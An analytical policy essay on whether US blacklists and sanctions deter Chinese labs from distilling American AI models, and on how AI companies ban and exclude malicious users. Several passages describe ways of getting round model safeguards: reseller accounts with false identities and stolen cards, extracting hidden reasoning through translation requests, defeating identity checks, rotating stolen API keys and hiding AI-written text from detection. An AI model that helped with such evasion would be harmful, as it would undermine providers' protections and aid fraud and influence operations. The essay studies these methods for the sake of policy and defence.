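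The loss of some American customers would be new. If BIS listed Moonshot for all items subject to the EAR, a US engineer would seem to need a licence to paste unpublished source code into its online service. Companies that run Kimi's published weights on their own machines, or through an American hosting firm, would not need a licence to do the same. The listing would therefore push American users from Moonshot's paid service to free copies of the same model, so Moonshot would lose revenue but its model would stay in use.

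IAPS argues that a listing would also warn cloud providers, chip distributors and equipment vendors that dealing with the company is risky. Evidence from earlier listings supports this, since American suppliers then dropped even unlisted Chinese customers. Suppose Moonshot rents 600 H100s at each of five unconnected Asian data centres that have no other Chinese customers, so that each stays under the limit in the remote-access rule. If two of the operators dropped Moonshot after a listing, it would lose 1,200 processors, or 40 percent, even though renting to it would still be legal. Nobody knows how operators would react. Z.ai's experience suggests that some would keep renting, but Z.ai was on the list when renting was hardly regulated.

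An SDN entry would hurt much more. American companies could not subscribe to Kimi, American investors could not buy Moonshot's shares if it went public, and foreign banks with business in dollars would be wary of handling its payments. A January 2025 Treasury rule already restricts American investment in Chinese developers of very large AI models, but it makes exceptions for publicly traded shares, so an SDN entry would matter most around the time of a Hong Kong offering. SenseTime's offering survived a narrower ban with help from Chinese state-backed funds, and Moonshot's might too.

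Even putting Moonshot on the SDN list would take away little of what it needs to train a model. The remote-access rule directly threatens those resources, as Moonshot's forecast of longer gaps between releases suggests. Because that rule already affects Moonshot's main vulnerability, an evaluator would have great trouble separating its effects from those of a listing added now.

### How a listed company can get answers without being a customer

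Neither list does much to stop the copying. In 2025 Anthropic, which already barred customers in China, also barred companies elsewhere that Chinese firms control. This is in effect a private blacklist of a whole country's companies, broader than a BIS listing of Moonshot would be. Chinese labs evaded it by using accounts held by other people.

Proxy services that resell access, known in China as transfer stations, open accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, or use access codes stolen from legitimate customers. They spread their traffic across Anthropic's own service and third-party cloud platforms, so blocking one account or even one route doesn't cut off their customers.

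A company can also copy a model without sending it any requests. Some resellers keep their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them as training data, often without the customers' knowledge. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts this way. SenseTime has been on the Entity List since 2019, but the seller probably didn't need to check the list, because BIS is unlikely to control a file of old conversations.

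Xiaomi saved its own users' sessions with its MiMo models, then replayed them to Claude through more than 1,500 accounts. This gave it Claude's answers to realistic problems. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial partly to attract foreign developers whose work it could use, since most of the copying began as the trial was ending.

IAPS points out that the 2022 act covers anyone who gave significant support to the theft of a trade secret, which could include resellers. But blacklisting an individual reseller would probably delay its customers by only days or weeks, because a reseller needs little that a US list controls. It doesn't import chips, it can pay with stolen cards, and it can reopen under another name faster than the trading companies that replaced Tenco. The threat of blacklisting would be more likely to deter companies that have a reputation to protect, such as a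 cloud platform or a large service that routes requests to different AI models.

### What Anthropic's October safeguards achieved

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports that new methods had cut the data harvested by copiers by roughly 90 to 99 percent. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), this figure counts the reasoning tokens that copiers extracted from Claude. It does not cover Claude's final answers, which copiers can still collect.

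An experiment by Anthropic indicates how much copiers lose when they get only summaries of a model's reasoning. According to 许's report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Anthropic trained one model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. The first scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The second scored 71.8 percent, which means it failed 44 percent more often. That is a substantial handicap, but 71.8 percent is still a strong score, so copiers who get only the summaries have good reason to continue.

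The safeguards work in three ways, according to the same report:

- Anthropic restricts who can use Claude's stored reasoning. Besides stopping new accounts from editing the earlier conversation, it prevents older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones.
- A two-stage detection system looks for attempts to extract the reasoning, for example by asking Claude to translate it into another language, and blocks them.
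- Repeated attempts cost more. Suspicious accounts get lower usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for many of the requests it blocks.

It also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after an attack began.

These measures affect honest customers too. Anthropic says its detection system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 percent of requests. Suppose one request in a thousand is an attack and the system catches 90 percent of them. Out of a million requests, it would block 900 attacks and, at the maximum error rate, about 1,000 honest requests. Honest customers would then have made more than half of the blocked requests, and would also pay for those requests. The share would be lower if the error rate is well below the maximum or if attacks are more common.

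Anthropic says it also gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. At an illustrative average price of $5 per million tokens, two trillion tokens would bring in $10 million. A smaller AI company might keep such customers, and Anthropic warned that distillers will move to less protected models if other developers do not adopt similar defences.

Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so a copier that found an undetected method would make the reduction look larger than it was. Copiers may also have cut back partly out of fear, because over the same months the Treasury threatened sanctions and US agencies issued their advisory. Still, two facts suggest that the safeguards caused most of the reduction. Moonshot reportedly switched models instead of stopping, and a source told Reuters that the safeguards had helped to delay Z.ai's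 next model. Z.ai was already on the Entity List, so the list could not have deterred it any further.

A government that wants less copying may therefore do better to help AI companies defend themselves than to blacklist the copiers. An easy first step is to let the companies cooperate. Just Security cites a Bloomberg report from April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shared only limited information about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. The Law Reform Institute has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance like their 2014 statement, which reassured companies that they could share information about cyberattacks.

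### The proposals in Washington

The most developed proposal is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 43–0 on 22 April. The committee vote is its last known step. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends at the start of January unless Congress passes it first, either on its own or as part of the annual defence bill. Just Security thought the defence bill route was possible.

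The Commerce Department would have 180 days to identify the companies that extracted capabilities from American models and the resellers that helped them. The End-User Review Committee would then vote on adding those companies and their majority-owned affiliates to the Entity List. The president could also freeze their assets under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most Treasury sanctions. The government would publish the attackers' names whether or not it imposed penalties.

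Even if the bill became law in December, the first assessment would not be due until June 2027. Chinese developers have been releasing major models roughly every six months, so Moonshot could have published another by then. The affiliate provision would prevent the easiest kind of evasion, using a subsidiary, but not the use of resellers.

IAPS's follow-up memo *AI Distillation Attacks*, written shortly before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, supported the bill but recommended changes. These included legal protection for companies that share information, a way for agencies to pass the evidence to each other, and a ban on federal agencies using the attackers' models. IAPS also asked Congress to declare that extracting a model's capabilities counts as activity connected to trade-secret theft, which would settle the main legal question about the 2022 act without waiting for a court.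 It criticised the April White House memorandum for ignoring the computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad, a gap that BIS has since largely closed.

A Just Security article proposes sanctioning the labs in stages, starting with the Entity List, then intermediate measures, and finally asset freezes. Resellers would also face sanctions. The article favours letting the president decide whether to impose sanctions, because the government could then offer to hold off if a company stops. This makes sense, but the Entity List is a poor tool for such a bargain. The committee must vote unanimously to remove a company, so a listed lab that gave up its fraudulent accounts could not be confident of getting off the list.

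Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the clearest threat in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* quotes him warning that if Chinese firms' covert distillation crossed into theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". As far as anyone knows, the US has imposed neither for copying, and each month without action makes the threat less credible.

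Other proposals target the use of Chinese models in the United States, which the Entity List leaves legal. Zhou describes two that had not become law by mid-October. H.R. 10670 would stop federal agencies from using or buying AI models from certain foreign developers, including software built on them. A clause in the Senate's defence bill would similarly restrict the Pentagon's use of models from ten named Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and of models substantially derived from theirs. The developers would lose some American business under these measures, and other companies could become wary of relying on their models, but the measures would not affect how the developers train them.

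### Why DeepSeek is still off the list

The interagency panel had approved DeepSeek's listing by June, but the White House held back. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, reports that the White House wanted to avoid escalating tensions around a meeting between Trump and Xi. The administration had good reason to worry, because China had answered the Affiliates Rule with controls on rare earths, and the truce that suspended both was still in force.

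Officials wanted to list DeepSeek for helping China's military and intelligence services, not for distilling American models. IAPS cites two studies that support this reason. One examined more than 9,000 Chinese military tenders from 2023 and 2024 and found that the armed forces were seeking to use AI, including DeepSeek's models. The other found DeepSeek's models in military and public-security settings. This evidence comes from Chinese documents and doesn't depend on an American competitor's logs.

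Blacklisting DeepSeek for its military ties would do little to deter copying, because a company listed for serving the army would stay on the list even if it closed its Claude accounts. To deter copying, BIS would have to cite it as a reason for the listing and say what the company could do to get off the list.

The delay gave DeepSeek months to stock up on servers and find other suppliers, so a listing now would probably constrain it less than one in June would have. The White House may have been holding back the listing to use in negotiations, but such a threat becomes less effective as the target prepares for it.

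Despite its concern about Beijing, the administration adopted the remote-access rule in November. The rule probably matters more to DeepSeek and Moonshot than a listing would. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The administration may have been more willing to adopt it because a rule covering every Chinese company is less of a public insult than blacklisting a national champion. China's reaction to the Pentagon's largely symbolic list in June suggests that such insults matter to Beijing.

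### Objections to listing copiers

Some critics object that distillation is a normal technique. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that some prominent early research on reasoning models was built on Google's Gemini. The White House partly agrees. In July, Kratsios said that legitimate distillation plays a "vital role", and objected to covert copying on an industrial scale. Officials could therefore base a listing on the fake identities, stolen cards and resold access, which are hard to defend as research practice. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid much more than this, and a government that punished every breach of them would be enforcing the companies' commercial interests.

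The longest Chinese reply is Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). It points out that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built their Alpaca and Vicuna models from the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models or from conversations with them, and nobody called it theft. It also cites Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The paper argues that American companies want to protect their huge investments from cheaper competitors and have persuaded their government to treat a commercial dispute as a security threat.

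The charge of double standards is partly fair, but the Stanford and Berkeley teams published what they did, and neither used thousands of false accounts. The article also argues that distillation contributes little, because Chinese labs' real advances are in model design and reinforcement learning. Yet it predicts that the American crackdown could suddenly raise the cost of late-stage training in the short term and cause a shortage of good synthetic data. If losing access to American models would do that, distillation must be contributing something. In the longer term, the article expects the restrictions to push Chinese developers to innovate more themselves. People make the same argument about Huawei.

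IAPS also accepts that copied answers do not always improve a model and may not help with reinforcement learning, which limits what a listing could achieve. If copying saves a lab two months on each model and it stops because of a listing, its next model is delayed by two months. That delay may be worth having but will not change who leads. If copying saves only a week, the benefit is hardly worth a dispute over rare earths. Nobody outside the labs knows which figure is closer to the truth.

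A listing cannot recall a model that is already public. Anyone can keep running Kimi K3, and other Chinese labs can learn from its weights and published methods. Just Security cites an analysis which found that capabilities a few labs had extracted were spreading to others in this way, beyond the reach of controls on named companies. A listing can affect only future models, so its value depends on how much copying would contribute to them.

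American companies that use these models have reason to worry about the SDN List. A Cursor employee said that Kimi K2.5 accounted for about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2. An Entity List entry would not stop Cursor from using Kimi's weights, although Axios described such a listing as effectively cutting off American access without a licence. An SDN entry could put that use in real doubt, because Moonshot licenses the weights. The court that freed Tornado Cash relied on the fact that nobody owned or controlled its code, and Moonshot may well count as the owner of Kimi's weights. The Treasury could avoid most of the disruption by issuing a general licence for models published before the listing.

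China may also carry out its threat of countermeasures, and its controls on rare earths show that it can impose large costs. Supporters of sanctions reply that copying will continue as long as copiers face no consequences. They are probably right that an accusation alone changes little, but adding Moonshot to the Entity List would also do it little harm. The United States would risk retaliation on roughly the scale of the DeepSeek case for a measure that leaves Moonshot's rented processors, published models and resellers largely untouched.

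A threat might work better against Alibaba. Anthropic attributes by far the largest copying campaign to it, and unlike Moonshot it has shares traded in New York and a large international business. Alibaba would lose far more from an SDN entry than distillation could plausibly save it, so a specific private warning, with evidence and a deadline, might change its behaviour. But following through on the threat would also hurt many American investors and probably bring a much stronger response from Beijing, so Alibaba's executives may doubt that Washington would carry it out.

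## Whether to blacklist people who misuse models

Scammers, hackers and propagandists usually want a model's help with a task and have no need to copy it. The blacklists that affect them most are those of the AI companies, which close the accounts of people who break their terms of use. US companies also cannot legally serve anyone on the SDN List, but few of the people AI companies ban are likely to be on it.

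### What a ban takes away

A ban closes an account, and the company can also refuse the email address, phone number, payment card or network address that the user signed up with. Excluding the person is much harder, because anyone can get a new email address in a minute.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who had planned for bans. The developer signed up with temporary email addresses, used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned it. Closing those accounts barely hindered the developer. OpenAI also worked with a code-hosting site to take down the page that distributed the malware, which probably disrupted the operation more.

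How much a ban hinders an operation also depends on how much the operation relied on the model. In October 2026 OpenAI banned the accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign (OpenAI, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*). The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of the centre's published material was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

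The ban took away the operators' writing assistant, but they kept the centre, its staff and their press contacts. OpenAI rated the campaign Category 5 on a six-point scale of how far campaigns spread, the first it had disrupted at that level. The Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that campaigns that got stories into established news outlets seem to have reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. Publishing the findings may have hurt the operation more than the ban did, because it told the centre's employees and the editors who they were dealing with. It is not publicly known whether the centre has closed.

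A French advertising agency depended on its model far more. Anthropic found that the agency had used a single account to write and rewrite stories for about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Closing that account stopped production, at least until the agency connected another model. Rewriting news stories is easy, so a replacement would not have needed to be very good.

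### How many come back

Several groups have returned after a ban or moved to another company's model:

| Group | First ban | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| STORM-2035, probably linked to Iran | August 2024 | Back on ChatGPT by June 2025, writing posts for X only |
| Stop News, from Russia | 2024 | Back on ChatGPT by October 2025, with fewer images and more video |
| A2Z, an influence operation | 2024 | The same actor ran a campaign on Anthropic's model, which Anthropic exposed in 2025 |

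The last two cases come from the October update of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). OpenAI also reports there that large scam centres very often try to restart after a ban, changing some of their habits to avoid detection, but it gives no count.

By then OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. Three known cases would be about 7 percent of them, but that is a minimum, because networks banned in the autumn of 2025 had had little time to return and OpenAI can count only the returns it detects. It learned where A2Z had gone only because Anthropic published a detailed report. Some groups are also learning to hide. One scam network told ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing.

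*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, but doesn't report how many belonged to people the company had banned before. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, but the figures provide no evidence that bans discouraged the more dangerous users.

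The groups that returned had small audiences. STORM-2035's typical posts got 150 to 350 views and no likes, and the main X account of Stop News had 172 followers. But many influence campaigns attract little attention even without a ban. Stop News did use far fewer AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta published reports on it, according to the French government agency VIGINUM. STORM-2035 had also used Instagram and websites before its ban. It may have given them up or moved that work to accounts that OpenAI hasn't found.

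A rough calculation shows what would make a ban bite. If a company takes 30 days to notice that a banned user has returned, and the user needs one day to get another account, the user has access for 30 days out of every 31:

| Hypothetical days before detection | Days to get a new account | Share of time with access |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 97% |
| 30 | 10 | 75% |
| 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 10 | 23% |

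Detecting users ten times faster helps exactly as much as making re-entry ten times slower, and doing both helps far more than doing either alone. Thirty days is not a pessimistic assumption, since Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who worked for a month using stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model.

### Blocking whole countries

OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse customers in certain countries, including China and Russia. The best-known test of such a block looked at scientists in ChatGPT's first year. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT-polished abstracts by telltale words such as "delve", then applied it to preprints (papers posted before peer review).

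A study of preprints found no significant difference in ChatGPT use between countries with and without legal access through early February 2023, when ChatGPT had no major public rival. It estimated that by August 2023 ChatGPT had helped with about 22 percent of preprints from China and 11 percent of those from countries where it was legal. The first major Chinese chatbot opened to the general public only at the end of that month, so it can't explain the gap. Sellers quickly began to offer approved accounts, foreign phone numbers and relay servers.

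Scientists who write in a second language have more use for ChatGPT, so Chinese use might have been higher without the block. To test this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was again higher where OpenAI prohibited it. The comparison makes a large effect from the block unlikely but can't rule one out, since China and South Korea differ in many other ways. The study's method also detects whether someone used ChatGPT at all, not how much. A block could fail to stop scientists from occasionally polishing an abstract and still make it expensive to run thousands of requests a day.

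Italy offers a cleaner test because ChatGPT was unavailable there for only four weeks in spring 2023. Economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks also increased.

Later cases suggest that people still get around country blocks. The Russian operators in the October 2026 case used virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. So did users in a group that OpenAI had banned that August for promoting a self-described expert community in Israel, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes the same method among users who were probably in China. These cases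 include only people OpenAI caught, so they don't show how many others gave up. If Anthropic is right about Alibaba's use of Claude, a block can also fail on an industrial scale.

### Checking identities

An identity check slows re-entry because a person has few passports. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked some business customers for a government identity document before they can use its most advanced models, and one document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. In the calculation above, a banned user who waited 90 days and then went undetected for 30 would have access a quarter of the time.

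Few determined criminals would wait out a ban. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking group that created verified accounts in bulk on cryptocurrency exchanges and marketplaces, using software to get through the sites' identity checks. The group also sent victims to a fake verification page that passed their details to the real one. Once a victim had completed the genuine check, the group took over the verified session.

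Someone using a stolen API key avoids the check, because the account belongs to an honest customer who has already passed it. The French-speaking hacktivist rotated among several stolen keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. Banning the accounts would have hurt the victims, and replacing the keys would have worked only until the hacktivist's software found more.

Identity checks also burden honest users, such as dissidents who would be in danger if their names leaked. Anthropic limits this burden by checking only some people. Its most capable models block certain cybersecurity requests by default, and security professionals can apply to a verification programme to continue that work. A banned hacker who opens a new account therefore gets a model that refuses the requests that would help them most. This seems better than requiring identification from every user.

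### Sharing the names of banned users

AI companies already share some information. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to a Chinese influence operation that argued both sides of American political disputes, and OpenAI routinely passes technical clues from its investigations to other companies. A shared list of banned users would go further, since a scammer banned by one company would be barred from the others too.

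The main danger is banning innocent people. OpenAI acknowledges that a meaningful share of suspicious activity falls into a "gray zone", such as translating a text or building a website, which could be innocent or part of a scam. Suppose five companies each wrongly ban 10,000 different people a year. Today each of those 50,000 people loses one service. If every company automatically copied the others' bans, each person would lose all five and have few good alternatives. European privacy law also tightly restricts how private companies handle data about criminal offences.

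Competition law is a further obstacle. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to refuse anyone whom one of them had banned, the agreement could look like a boycott by competitors, particularly if the banned customer was a small AI company. It is safer for each company to pass on its evidence and let the others decide for themselves. British lenders do something similar through Cifas, a fraud-prevention organisation. Members report fraud cases to a shared database, but they are not supposed to reject an applicant solely because of an entry.

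### Taking resellers to court

A company can also sue. In December 2024 Microsoft filed a case in Virginia against a group that had stolen its customers' API keys and sold access to Microsoft's AI services, along with software for getting around the safeguards. Buyers made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

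The lawsuit removed the group's website and frightened some members into blaming one another in messages to Microsoft's lawyers, neither of which a ban could have done. It has not ended the trade in stolen keys, which Anthropic still described as flourishing in September 2026. Court action is slow and expensive, so it makes most sense against a reseller who supplies many abusers.

### When government sanctions add something

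Governments have rarely cited the use of AI as a reason for sanctions. The clearest case is the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in Moscow, which the US Treasury put on the SDN List on 31 December 2024 together with its director, Valery Korovin. The Treasury said the centre worked for Russian military intelligence and had used generative AI to produce disinformation for a network of at least 100 fake news websites. It also said the centre had built its own server for the AI tools to avoid foreign hosting companies that might block it.

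Because of that server, the sanctions had little to cut off. The security company Recorded Future reported in September 2025 that the network of fake sites had added at least 200 sites since March and was generating articles with modified versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. The sanctions may have made it harder for the centre to pay people abroad, but they did not stop the websites.

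Other sanctioned propagandists have used American models. According to a 2024 news report reposted by Vulners, a security database, OpenAI found its models in use by Doppelganger, a Russian network that the Treasury had sanctioned that March. It is unclear from the report whether the use came before or after the sanctions. The European Union sanctioned Mikhail Zvinchuk, the founder of the Russian media network Rybar, in 2023, but OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts linked to Rybar that were still using ChatGPT in August 2025. European sanctions don't bind an American company's business outside Europe, but the case shows that listing a founder does little to identify the people using the models.

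Adding a person to the SDN list gives American AI companies a stronger reason to check whether that person is a user, because the Treasury can fine a company that serves a listed person, even unknowingly. That helps only if the company knows its users' names. OpenAI already bars all users in Russia, so listing another person there takes away no access to its models that they were allowed to have.

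Sanctions do add something when the target has money or property abroad. In October 2025 the United States and Britain sanctioned the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that they accused of running scam compounds, and Britain froze its London properties. AI was not the main reason for the sanctions, but losing its bank accounts can hurt a scam company like this far more than losing its ChatGPT accounts. The same would be true of an advertising agency that sells influence campaigns, since it needs clients and a way to be paid. Someone running a small operation from home in Russia or Iran usually has neither to lose, and, as with ransomware gangs, officials would first have to find out who that person is.

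### When an open-weight model is good enough

Nobody can ban a person from a model that runs on that person's own computer. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. According to the user's reports, the wider effort employed hundreds of people and ran Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own machines. The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by two weeks at most, if at all. The campaign failed to find an audience, but the refusal had little to do with that.

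Open-weight models are already good enough for writing comments, translating scam messages and inventing fake journalists. Banned users lose some convenience, and perhaps some quality in less common languages, but no identity check or shared list can put them to much more trouble than setting up a free model.

Advanced hacking is different for now, because the open-weight Kimi K3 did far worse than the best proprietary models in the US and British government tests. Criminals seem to recognise the difference. The Russian-speaking group that defeated identity checks also attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. It probably would not have done so if a free model had worked as well. Strict bans and identity checks are therefore most useful for the strongest closed models, and only until open-weight models catch up. Z.ai withheld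 the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, which suggests that this may happen soon.

As open-weight models improve, companies also have more reason to hesitate before banning someone. A malware developer who uses ChatGPT shows OpenAI the code, and the Chinese user showed it the campaign's progress reports. OpenAI could no longer see what either was doing if they moved to a model on their own machines. Watching a suspect for a few weeks may lead investigators to victims and accomplices, but the company is then knowingly serving someone who may be doing harm. That is easier to justify for a propagandist whose videos get almost no views than for a hacker who already has access to a hospital's network.
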